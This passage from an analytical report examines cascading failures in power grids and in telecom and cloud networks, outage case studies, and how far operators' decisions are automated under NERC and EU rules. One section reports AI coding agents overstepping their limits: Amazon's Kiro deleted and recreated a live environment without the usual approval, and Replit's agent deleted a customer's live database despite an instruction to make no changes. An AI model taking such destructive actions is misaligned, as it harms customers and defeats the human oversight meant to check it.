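|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 83 | 50 |
| None, or more than 10 | 17 | 35 |
| All blackouts | 100 | 85 |

The operators' help raises the total cost to customers if the average blackout in the second row costs more than about 1.8 times as much as the average one in the first. Large cascades easily cost that much more. But the second row also includes blackouts in which no line fails and the grid can't deliver enough power, and many of those may be small. The 110 percent increase therefore doesn't show that large cascades more than doubled.

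The increase happens because the grid gradually runs closer to its limits. When operators prevent a small blackout, they also prevent the upgrade that would have followed. Demand keeps growing, so more lines approach their limits at the same time. Eventually a failure overloads more than 10 lines at once, and the operators can't cope.

The upgrade rule makes this hard to avoid. With the 2019 settings, a line's load grows 2 percent a year on average and each upgrade adds 7 percent to its limit, so a typical line needs an upgrade about every three and a half years to keep pace. A line is upgraded only when it is involved in a blackout, so in the long run each line has to be involved in blackouts about equally often, however good the operators are. If operators prevent many of the small blackouts, the upgrades have to come from large blackouts that involve many lines at once.

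Carreras, Lynch and colleagues compare this to fighting forest fires. Crews who put out every small fire let fuel build up, and a later fire can then grow too large for them to control. The mechanism is similar, but dry wood accumulates on its own, while a grid loses its margin because its owners choose not to add capacity.

Operators prevent small blackouts from the first day, but the harm comes years later, once the margin has disappeared. If demand grew 2 percent a year and nobody added capacity, loading would take about nine years to rise from 75 to 90 percent. In Wang and colleagues' model, 90 percent loading is enough to produce a heavy tail even with perfect operators. A regulator who compared the five years before and after an improvement in control rooms, whether it came from operators or software, could see fewer blackouts and miss the growing danger.

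How much of this carries over to real grids depends mainly on how companies decide what to upgrade. If they strengthened every line that came close to its limit, whether or not it had been in a blackout, preventing small blackouts would no longer prevent upgrades. Real companies plan ahead to meet the N-1 rule, but they also spent heavily after the blackouts of 2003. The effect should therefore be weaker than in OPA, and it would mostly disappear if demand stopped growing.

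Later work by the same research group found similar effects. *The impact of risk-averse operation on the likelihood of extreme events* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2009) used a simpler model of an infrastructure system run by two agents, who could be cautious or risk-taking. Cautious operation made failures less frequent but extreme events more likely. *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (Newman, Carreras and colleagues) also found a milder outcome, in which some measures reduce blackouts of all sizes but leave the ratio of large to small ones unchanged, so the heavy tail remains. Since the group built all of these models on similar assumptions about growth and upgrades, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

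### A smaller blackout today, a larger one later

The short and long simulations are consistent. In Anghel and colleagues' simulation, operators reduce a loss of 974 megawatts to 73 on a grid with fixed capacity. In OPA, operators also make individual failures smaller, but the grid changes in response. Operators can therefore shrink nearly every failure they face and still leave the grid more vulnerable to the ones they can't handle.

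If both results hold for real grids, the danger from removing operators depends on when we measure it.

| Stage | Spare capacity | Operators' help | Likely blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after operators improve | Still ample | Yes | Fewer of all sizes |
| Years later | Thin | Yes | Fewer small ones, more large ones |
| Soon after operators leave | Still thin | No | More of all sizes |
| Years after that | Restored by upgrades | No | More small ones, fewer large ones than in the previous stage |

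We can infer from the two results that the worst stage comes just after operators leave, when the grid still has the thin margins that their help made possible. Nobody has simulated this transition, and OPA's long-run averages don't cover it. Italy's grid was in a similar position for half an hour in 2003, when it depended on operators to stop its pumps and nobody did so in time.

Here, an outage record would understate how far a given failure would spread without operators. It may also overstate the number of large blackouts on a grid that had never relied on operators, because the record comes from a grid that had adapted to their help.

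### How well the models match real grids

Researchers have checked these models against real grids to very different degrees, and none has checked the part that matters most here.

| Model | Operators compared | Link to real grids |
|---|---|---|
| Anghel and colleagues | No response and an immediate one | Line-failure rate and repair times not fitted to utility data |
| Spiewak and colleagues | None | Real layout of the western grid, with approximate supply and demand |
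| Wang and colleagues | Perfect and fallible | Error rates from a nuclear-industry method and operator interviews; line capacities estimated |
| OPA | With and without help on up to 10 lines | Reproduces western blackout sizes and line outages after tuning |

Newer models mostly improve the description of the grid. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems Framework (2026)* gives each line a chance of failing that rises smoothly with its load, and recalculates the flows at each stage on a 39-node test grid. In this model, the risk depends on both the line that fails first and the path the cascade takes. Nesti and colleagues argued that blackout sizes follow a power law because demand does. *Scale-free cascading failures (2024)* and *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks (2026)* extend that argument to much more general networks.

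OPA has the strongest validation. Carreras and colleagues compared its results with the sizes of real blackouts in the western grid and with 8,864 line outages that one western utility recorded over 10 years. Two smaller versions of the grid matched well. The most detailed version, with 19,402 nodes, matched badly at first. More than half of its lines were on branches with few or no alternative routes, and it matched well only after the researchers made overloaded lines on those branches one-tenth as likely to fail.

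In OPA, that chance also implicitly includes the effect of real operators. Carreras and colleagues explain that it combines several real-world factors and is hard to measure, so they adjust it within a reasonable range until the model fits the data. The data come from a grid with human operators. If the operators relieved some overloads before the lines failed, the fitted value is lower than it would be without them. To simulate the same grid with no operators, a researcher would have to raise the value, but couldn't tell by how much from a good fit to past blackouts.

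## Repeat the analysis for telecom and cloud outages

A blackout spreads when power shifts onto lines that can't carry it. Phone and computer networks can fail in a similar way, when traffic from a failed machine overloads the next one. Thousands of their machines may also run the same software and take instructions from the same place, so one bad update or setting can reach all of them within seconds or minutes. Spare machines offer little protection against such common-mode failures, because they usually run the same software.

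### Reach and duration

Operators can limit an outage's reach only while the fault is still spreading, but they can shorten the outage at any point until it ends.

In the two-phase model, operators can act only in the slow phase, and a bad update that goes everywhere at once has no slow phase. For failures like that, the reach of past outages would be a fair guide to how far similar outages would spread without operators.

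Duration needs a separate calculation. Suppose engineers repair an outage at a constant rate $r_o$ and automatic recovery repairs it at a rate $r_a$. The chance that it lasts longer than $t$ is

$$P(D>t)=e^{-(r_a+r_o)t}.$$

If engineers alone would take 10 hours on average to end an outage and automatic recovery alone would take 100, together they would take about nine. Without the engineers, the average rises to 100 hours. If automatic recovery can't fix the fault at all, $r_a$ is zero and the outage never ends. Past durations could therefore be a badly misleading guide to outages without engineers, even where past reach is not.

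### AT&T, January 1990

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, equipment at an AT&T long-distance switch in New York developed a fault. The switch stopped taking calls, notified the other switches and reset itself, which took four to six seconds. This was routine, but AT&T had changed the software in December. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reprints an explanation by Larry Seese, the company's director of technology development.

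Under the old software, a neighbouring switch checked a second time that New York was back in service. To react faster, the new software treated the first call message from New York as confirmation. If a second message arrived while the neighbour was still updating its records, the neighbour's software failed and the switch shut itself down. When it recovered, it sent closely spaced messages that shut down other switches in the same way.

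All 114 switches had the same flaw. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper (Burke, 1995), describes warnings spreading across the control centre's screens within seconds. Managers saw them at once, but their standard procedures didn't work. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reported that the disruption lasted from about 2:25 pm to 11:30 pm and that only 83 million of the 148 million calls dialled that day went through.

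Engineers reduced the number of messages between switches, which gave each switch time to finish resetting, and they overrode the faulty program. It's hard to tell how much this shortened the outage, because Burke writes that the network stabilised once traffic was low enough. Traffic falls late in the evening, so the outage might have ended that night without the engineers' intervention. But the flaw would still have been there the next time a switch reset during a busy period.

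### Facebook and Rogers: engineers without access

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began with a maintenance command meant to measure capacity on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. Facebook had a tool for blocking such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this command (Facebook, 2021).

An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If one of these servers can't reach the data centres, it withdraws the route that the rest of the internet uses to reach it. This is sensible when a single site has a bad connection, but this time every site had lost its connection, so all the servers withdrew their routes.

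*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, gives the timing as seen from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A burst of routing changes came at about 15:40 UTC, and the name facebook.com stopped working about 10 minutes later. It worked again at 21:20.

Facebook's engineers couldn't log in through the normal network or the backup, and many of their diagnostic tools failed without DNS. They had to go to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. After reconnecting the backbone, they restored services gradually because power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They had practised this kind of restart in drills, but never for the loss of the whole backbone.

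Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, had similar trouble on 8 July 2022. At 4:43 am, during an upgrade, its staff deleted a filter that limited how many internet routes its distribution routers passed to the core routers. Gateways in the core began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the extra routes had overwhelmed every core router. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many couldn't call emergency services. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, the outage lasted until 7:00 am the next day.

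Finding the cause took about 14 of those 26 hours. The network that engineers used to manage the routers ran through the failed core, so they couldn't reach the equipment or, at first, its error logs. Most of them also had Rogers phones. Staff reached the control centre after two hours and seven minutes, and Rogers sent SIM cards from other companies to its remote sites after nearly five hours. Engineers had made several changes that night and first concentrated on the core routers, but the faulty change was in the distribution routers. If working access had let them find the cause in one hour, the outage would have lasted about 13 hours and still affected the same 12 million customers.

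Software had also weakened a human check before the outage. Rogers first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to "Low" because the earlier phases had gone well. The sixth phase therefore needed no laboratory test or senior approval.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a new file of rules for detecting attacks. One rule needed a 21st input value, but the software on the machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says nobody had noticed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software had never needed to read it. The program that checked new files was also written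 to expect 21 values.

CrowdStrike replaced the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing the faulty version, according to the times in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million machines crashed. The withdrawal did limit the outage's reach, because machines that came online after 05:27 were safe. The bad file went out just after midnight in New York, when many office computers in the Americas were probably off. The withdrawal may have protected those computers more than the ones already running.

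Replacing the file didn't repair the machines that had crashed. The software loads early in startup, so many crashed again before they could download the good file, and someone had to fix them one at a time. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99 percent of the company's Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, nearly 11 days after the bad file went out. Withdrawing the file took about half a percent of that time.

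### AWS, October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses automatic programs to keep its DNS records up to date. One program writes plans that list the servers for each address. Three copies of a second program, working independently, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of these copies interfered with each other in northern Virginia, at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025:

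1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran unusually slowly.
2. A second copy installed a much newer plan.
3. The slow copy reached the main address for DynamoDB, a database service, and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy began its routine deletion of very old plans and deleted the one that was now in use.

The address then pointed to no servers, and none of the copies could install another plan. New connections to DynamoDB in the region failed immediately. Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes and had repaired it by 2:25 am, two hours and 37 minutes after it began.

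That was 18 percent of the outage, because other AWS services depended on DynamoDB. One of them manages AWS's physical servers through leases, which are permissions that must be renewed every few minutes. The leases had been expiring since 11:48 pm. When DynamoDB came back, the service tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before finishing, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, but from 4:14 am engineers limited new requests and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queue.

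Later that morning, an automatic system took working equipment out of service because health checks wrongly marked it as failed. Engineers turned the system off at 9:36 am. The event ended at 2:20 pm, after 14 and a half hours, although some customers' databases took until the next morning to recover.

DynamoDB's failure had no slow phase, so people had no time to limit it. The failure of the services that depended on it did have a slow phase. A faster DNS repair would have left fewer leases to renew and might have prevented the second failure, so people could still affect how many services failed.

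### Microsoft, November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 is the most instructive of the year because it spread much like a blackout and got past several safeguards. It began with a July update to the gateway servers that handle traffic for Microsoft's email service. The update contained a bug that could freeze a busy server. Microsoft released it in stages over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the bug because they used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, on which the bug was less severe, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

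Two other conditions raised the load. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meeting service, had moved to the same gateways after a separate problem. Nearly 14 percent of the gateways' capacity was also out of use, so each remaining server had to carry about 16 percent more. Microsoft first blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue, but its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the shortfall to planned maintenance. The report classes the combined conditions, including peak North American traffic, as normal.

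When a server froze, its traffic moved automatically to healthy servers, which then froze too. More than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. If demand stayed the same, each working server would by then have faced about five times its usual load. Gaps between groups of servers in different regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault prevented this.

Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that engineers received a high-priority alert at 16:20 UTC. Three hours later they worked out that traffic hadn't risen and that the high load came from missing servers. By then the cascade had reached its peak. Restarted servers froze again as soon as they received traffic, and after almost six hours nothing the engineers had tried was working. They couldn't quickly undo the months-old update, so they wrote a new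 one that restored the earlier code. The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026).

Operators had plenty of time to respond to this failure compared with the other network failures. At the invented grid rate of 0.04 per minute, they would fail to stop a two-hour cascade only about one time in 100. The actual rate must have been far lower while engineers misunderstood the cause. They also had some earlier warning, since Teams traffic had moved about 15 hours before the main outage and isolated servers had begun failing in some regions. Moving that traffic back might have prevented the cascade, but only someone who connected the two events would have had a reason to do it.

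### The times compared

| Outage | Trigger | Time to full reach | Time to notice | Human step that ended it | Total duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | A switch resets and returns | Probably minutes | Seconds | Reduced messages between switches and overrode the program | 9 hours |
| Facebook, 2021 | A maintenance command | About 10 minutes | Outsiders noticed within 11 minutes | Went to the data centres and reconnected the backbone | About 6 hours |
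| Rogers, 2022 | Deletion of a filter | 15 minutes | At most 77 minutes | Found the faulty change after 14 hours and restored service by region | 26 hours |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty rules file | At most 78 minutes | Under 78 minutes | Replaced the file, then repaired machines individually | Nearly 11 days |
| AWS, 2025 | Deletion of a DNS plan in use | Immediate for DynamoDB, hours for other services | Almost immediate | Restored DNS by hand, then limited requests and restarted machines | 14.5 hours |
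| Microsoft, 2026 | High load on servers with a hidden bug | Under 2 hours | Alert as email began to fail | Wrote an update restoring the old code | Nearly 24 hours |

The 77 minutes for Rogers is the time until its technology chief warned rival companies of the outage and of possible cyberattacks, so someone at Rogers must have noticed the outage earlier.

### Safeguards that build in a pause

A staged rollout slows a bad change so that people or software have time to catch it. Engineers send an update to a small group of machines, watch for problems, and then send it to larger groups. CrowdStrike didn't stage updates to its rules files until after the outage. If it had sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines first and waited, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

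Staging works less well when a bug needs rare conditions to appear. AT&T's new software ran for a month before it failed, and Microsoft's ran for more than three months. Staging also fails when a single machine can harm all the others. Rogers's outage started with a change to one distribution router, but the routes it released spread through the shared core.

Automatic rollback returns a machine to its earlier settings, for instance if the engineer loses contact with it before confirming a change. Rogers hadn't set this up, although Xona Partners found it unclear whether rollback would have helped on the distribution routers. Rollback also requires a working machine and an earlier state to return to. In the CrowdStrike outage, customers' machines couldn't stay running, and in the AWS outage, AWS's programs had deleted the plan they needed.

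Rate limits cap how much can change, or how much traffic can arrive, in a given time. Xona Partners concluded that limiting the number of routes Rogers's core routers accepted could have prevented the outage. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic over many servers, can remove after failed health checks. In the growth-and-stopping model, a rate limit lowers $g$, so operators have a better chance of acting before a failure becomes large.

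Separate emergency access lets engineers reach equipment when the main network is down. It can shorten the repair considerably, but it doesn't slow the spread of a fault.

| Outage | Staged rollout | Automatic rollback | Rate limit | Emergency access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | A month of normal use hid the bug | Engineers replaced the program themselves | Missing between switches | Not a problem |
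| Facebook | Missing; one command affected the whole backbone | None that worked | Missing for route withdrawals | Failed with the main network |
| Rogers | In phases, but one router could affect the whole core | Missing | Missing on core routers | Missing |
| CrowdStrike | Missing | No help to crashed machines | Missing | Most repairs needed someone at the machine |
| AWS | Not a new release | Programs couldn't restore the plan | Missing for lease renewals and removal of equipment | Some internal tools failed for 87 minutes |
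| Microsoft | Completed without finding the bug | Couldn't quickly undo an old update | Barriers between regions failed | No sign of a problem |

### How little the public record contains

Six famous outages are far too few to fit the kind of curve that analysts fit to blackouts. The margin of error on a tail exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With six events, that is about 41 percent of the exponent, and reducing it to 10 percent would take 100 events. The six also aren't a random sample, because companies and regulators publish detailed accounts mainly of their worst failures.

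AWS commits to publishing summaries only for events with broad and significant effects, and to keeping them online for at least five years. Microsoft published its preliminary report where only account administrators could read it. The public version of the Rogers review redacts what happened in 14 of the 27 timeline entries, leaving only the time. Three months after publishing the summary, the regulator was still dealing with a request to release the confidential parts, according to CRTC's *Telecom* (2024).

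Phone companies have faced more pressure to report failures. In 1991, after AT&T's outage and several others, the US communications regulator proposed requiring them to report any failure to it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*.

Surveys cover more outages but contain little about their sizes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an Uptime Institute survey in which 57 percent of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. That gives one point on the size curve, and we'd need at least two to estimate its slope. The article's own list of outages includes drone strikes on data centres, an underground cable fault and software bugs. Fitting one curve to all of them would mix mechanisms that have little in common.

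Even duration depends on how we define the end of an outage. The CrowdStrike outage was the shortest of the six, at 78 minutes, if it ended when the company replaced the file, but by far the longest if it ended when nearly all machines were working again.

Published outage reports also omit prevented failures, as blackout records do. When a staged rollout or an alert engineer stops a bad update after a few hundred machines, the company usually has no reason to publish a report. Analysts can't count how often people kept a failure small, so the published cases will make human intervention look less effective than it is.

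### What people limited

The best evidence that people can limit reach comes from a smaller outage at Cloudflare in February 2026. A clean-up job meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all blocks. According to Haranas, it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, or 25 percent of the total, before engineers reversed the change. If the job would otherwise have run to the end, they kept the outage to a quarter of its possible reach. With repairs, the outage still lasted six hours.

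In the six larger outages, people did much less to limit the reach. Facebook's and Rogers's networks failed before anyone could respond. CrowdStrike's staff protected machines that hadn't yet received the file, and AWS's engineers probably kept some later failures from spreading further. Microsoft's engineers had time to limit the cascade but didn't understand it soon enough.

The design of the network often mattered more. *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Microsoft accidentally removed routes from equipment in its West US region in July 2026, which disrupted cloud services for five hours. Facebook's outage also involved lost routes and lasted about as long, but it affected the whole company instead of one region.

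People had a much larger effect on duration. Without manual repair, the AWS address would have stayed empty and most of the crashed CrowdStrike machines would probably have stayed down. Of the six systems, only AT&T's network might have recovered by itself within a day. For the others, the recorded duration mostly measures how long people took to find the fault, reach the equipment and fix it.

Some engineers prolonged the outage compared with an ideal response. Rogers's engineers looked in the wrong place, and Microsoft's returned servers to service before they could handle the traffic. But that doesn't mean the outages would have been shorter without them. People also made the changes that started the Facebook and Rogers outages, so replacing people could prevent some failures but make others harder to end.

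For sudden software failures, then, the reach of past outages is a better guide than their duration to what would happen in a network without human operators. How long an outage would last depends on whether something else can do the repairs, such as AI agents that diagnose and change computing systems. Those agents would also need access that doesn't depend on the failed network, and in Facebook's outage the repair required people inside the buildings.

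## List the decisions that have been automated

Software already does some of the operators' work, and how much it does partly determines how well old outage records describe today's networks. "Automated" can mean either that software suggests switching off a line or that it switches the line off itself, so the scale below sorts decisions by how much control a person still has.

| Level | What the software does | If nobody responds |
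|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests an action that a person carries out | Nothing happens |
| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees | Nothing happens |
| Acts unless stopped | Goes ahead, but a person can cancel or override it | The action goes ahead |
| Acts alone | Goes ahead before a person could realistically intervene | The action goes ahead |

The biggest change comes when software no longer needs approval, because an inattentive operator can't block the response. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio didn't know their lines were failing. Software that needed their approval to shed load might have waited all afternoon, while software that acted unless stopped would have shed it, and the operators wouldn't have known enough to intervene if that was a mistake.

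### Generation, switching and restoration

Operators once did nearly all of this work by hand, including forecasting demand, telling power plants how much to produce and reconnecting every line that had dropped out. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) describe how software took over much of it in recent decades in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*. Most of them work for the French and Dutch grid operators or for EPRI, so they know control rooms firsthand, though they also argue for more automation.

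Automatic generation control, the oldest of these programs, corrects the output of selected generators every few seconds to hold frequency steady. Market software sets the broader schedule, typically every five minutes in the United States. Both act unless an operator overrides them. A five-minute schedule means 288 runs a day, each covering many generators. Operators can hardly check every run, so in practice they watch for results that look wrong.

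Automatic reclosing, which reconnects a line after a brief fault, works without human action, as do special schemes that respond to specified failures. Software also checks whether the grid could survive another loss, but it only recommends how to respond to the results. Voltage control is being automated unevenly. Marot and colleagues wrote in 2022 that automatic voltage control was becoming a normal part of operations, but in April 2025 Spain's operators still had to switch their reactors manually.

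In most control centres, people still do planned switching, study the grid before taking equipment out of service, and deal with emergencies. Marot and colleagues expect operators' real-time work to shrink to managing unplanned outages that automatic reclosing hasn't fixed. They compare this to dispatching generators by hand when the automatic control breaks down. Operators would then handle little besides the slow phase of a cascade, the part of their work that matters most for the size of past blackouts.

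Automation has gone further on local networks. When a tree brings down a local line, software can locate the damaged section, open the switches on either side of it and supply the healthy sections from another line. Engineers call this fault location, isolation and service restoration. In 2014, the US Energy Department reviewed its use at five utilities and found that it reduced the number of customers interrupted in an event by up to 45 percent and the minutes they were without power by up to 51 percent. Some utilities let the software operate the switches by itself, while others had an operator approve the plan first. A list of products therefore won't show how much each utility has automated, because the same product can be used either way.

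### AI in the control room

Most of the AI that utilities now use makes predictions. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade publication's 2026 coverage, lists forecasting load and weather, finding trees that threaten power lines, and coordinating small power sources and flexible customers. Of these, only the coordination involves much direct control.

AI that recommends actions to operators in real time is mostly at an earlier stage. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) explains how such tools could help the Texas grid's operators decide faster in critical moments, but these are possible uses, not tools the control room relies on. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding the development of others. Utility Dive also describes demonstrations by utilities and software companies,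 and quotes Marc Spieler, a manager at the chipmaker NVIDIA, as saying that people will stay in the loop for now. NVIDIA profits if utilities adopt AI, so if anything we'd expect it to overstate their progress.

| Stage | Examples | Level |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Forecasts of demand, weather and outages | Advises, or feeds other software |
| Demonstrations | Tools that search a utility's records and answer staff questions | Advises |
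| Proposed or newly funded | Real-time recommendations to grid operators | Advises |

Dispatch software uses the demand and renewable forecasts in the first row to set generators, without anyone having to approve the forecasts. If a machine-learning model underestimates the evening peak, the error can reach the power plants with no human decision in between. We therefore have to rate the automation level of the whole chain from measurement to action, not just the forecast, based on the steps where a person could still intervene.

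### Contests for software that runs a grid

Researchers have taken automation much further in simulation. Since 2019, RTE, the French grid operator where Marot works, has organised a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each team submits a program that must keep a simulated grid running for days at a time, in five-minute steps. The program can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations and adjust generators. A line that stays overloaded for several steps disconnects, which can start a cascade.

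The 2020 contest had two tracks. In the first, a simulated opponent disconnected lines at unexpected moments. In the second, the grid was larger and the share of renewable power varied. Doing nothing scored 0, and the maximum was 100. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, with about 59 points in the first and about 25 in the second.

The best programs combined fixed rules with a trained model. Under the rules, they typically left the grid alone until a line came close to its limit. The model then picked promising actions from a shortened list, and the program tried them in a simulator before choosing one. The 2021 contest also rewarded programs for alerting a human operator before they got into trouble. The number of alarms was limited, so a program couldn't raise them all the time.

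These programs act alone, but only on simulated grids. The contests also left out load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest, and was the decision that mattered most in Ohio and Texas. A program couldn't shed load because a run ended as soon as any customer lost supply. A high score therefore shows that a program can prevent overloads early in the slow phase, but not how it would handle a grid that can survive only by shedding load.

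### Telecom and cloud networks

TM Forum, the phone companies' industry association, grades networks from 0 to 5 according to which tasks people still do. Its levels correspond only roughly to the ones above because they also cover planning, customer service and setting goals.

| TM Forum level | Who makes operating decisions | Nearest level on the four-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | None |
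| 1, assisted | People, with tools for repetitive work | Advises |
| 2, partial | People, while software carries out set tasks | Acts after approval |
| 3, conditional | People and software together | After approval, or unless stopped |
| 4, high | Software, within goals that people help set | Acts unless stopped |
| 5, full | Software, for all services | Acts alone |

China Mobile, the largest operator by customers, aimed to reach level 4 by 2025. Companies mostly grade themselves, and a single grade for a whole network hides large differences within it. A network could reroute traffic automatically but still need an engineer to approve every software update, so the grade is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular failure.

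For years, some cloud software has automatically moved traffic away from broken servers, removed equipment that fails a health check and updated address records. Each of these actions played a part in the AWS or Microsoft outages. AI agents are different because they take on the open-ended work that came afterwards: reading logs, working out what went wrong and changing the system to fix it.

Early measurements of that skill vary widely. In ITBench, a 2025 test by IBM researchers, agents resolved 13.8 percent of the simulated reliability incidents. In OpenRCA, another 2025 test, the best model found the cause of 11.3 percent of 335 failures from real company systems. Amazon said in December 2025 that its DevOps Agent had identified the cause in an estimated 86 percent or more of the internal cases it handled. That agent investigates a failure and proposes a repair, which engineers review.

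The tests and Amazon's estimate measure different things. The tests used hard failures and strict grading, whereas Amazon used its own cases and was promoting a product. The two tests also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the low figures are now mostly of historical interest. Neither kind of figure covers an agent working through an outage like Facebook's, in which the repair tools had also stopped working, and those are the failures that matter for the tail of outage sizes.

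### Outages in which an agent made the change

The best-documented case is a small outage in mid-December 2025. AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their spending. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Gizmodo reports that the outage affected part of mainland China.

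Amazon disputes the explanation. It says the cause was user error in setting access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It also says the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries about it. The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving another Amazon agent, but Amazon says that outage never happened.

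Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, Gizmodo reports, but in the December outage it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions than usual, so it acted without that approval. The permissions were at fault, as Amazon says, but its critics are also right that the agent chose a drastic remedy. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which restored the missing human step.

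A similar thing happened to a customer of Replit, a company whose agent writes and runs software. In July 2025 the agent deleted the customer's live database. The customer had told it to make no changes, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. In response, Replit separated the databases that agents use for development from the live ones.

Such cases may be hard to count later. According to press reports relayed by Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents in March 2026 named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and someone deleted the reference before staff were due to meet to discuss the trend. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. If a company records an AI agent's action as user error, an analyst comparing human-caused with AI-caused outages will put the outage in the wrong group. Federal blackout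 reports create a similar problem when they list deliberate load shedding as severe weather.

None of these cases is a cascade or comes close to the size of the large cloud outages. They are evidence that agents with access to live systems can cause outages, but we can't estimate a rate from them without knowing how many changes agents make safely.

### What North American rules reserve for people

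Under NERC's standards, three kinds of organisation can order load shedding: reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators. Each must act, or issue operating instructions, to keep its part of the grid reliable. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, and a system operator as an individual at a control centre. System operators at these organisations must hold a NERC certificate.

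Under these rules, software can recommend a cut, calculate its size and carry it out once an operator gives the order. Relays shed load without an order, under separate standards. But the definitions assume that a person gives the order, so a program that issued it would not fit them. MISO's 2025 decision in New Orleans therefore still counts as a human one under the rules, even though a limit in a computer model prompted it.

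NERC has discussed AI in real-time operations in a non-binding white paper. Its newest work on AI-related standards is about data centres as customers of the grid. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for those rules, which would not limit the AI a utility can put on its operators' screens.

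### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses the question directly through oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI in critical infrastructure. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

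Even then, systems in use before the December 2027 date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines. Public authorities must still make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A privately owned grid company that installs an AI controller in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore never have to comply.

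The draft guidelines also define the category narrowly. The AI has to be a "safety component", meaning it directly protects the infrastructure against physical harm, and it has to be used by a company that its government has designated as critical. Software that only optimises a network doesn't count. An AI agent that repairs a cloud service probably wouldn't count either, unless it also protected the equipment or the people near it.

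The line between high-risk AI and other AI is hard to draw for grids. Among the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about stability or shutdowns, but not if it finds them for an operator to check. Control rooms could reasonably describe the same product either way. The Commission also doesn't count a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand as high-risk, because the link to harm isn't direct, though it accepts that an error there could mislead market players and affect the grid's stability. As with demand forecasts, the law classifies a piece of software by what it does, while the risk depends on what the next piece does with its output.

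For systems that do qualify, the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. The text doesn't require anyone to approve each action, although two people must confirm a result from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. A grid controller that acts unless someone stops it could therefore comply with fewer human checks than Amazon normally requires for its coding agent.

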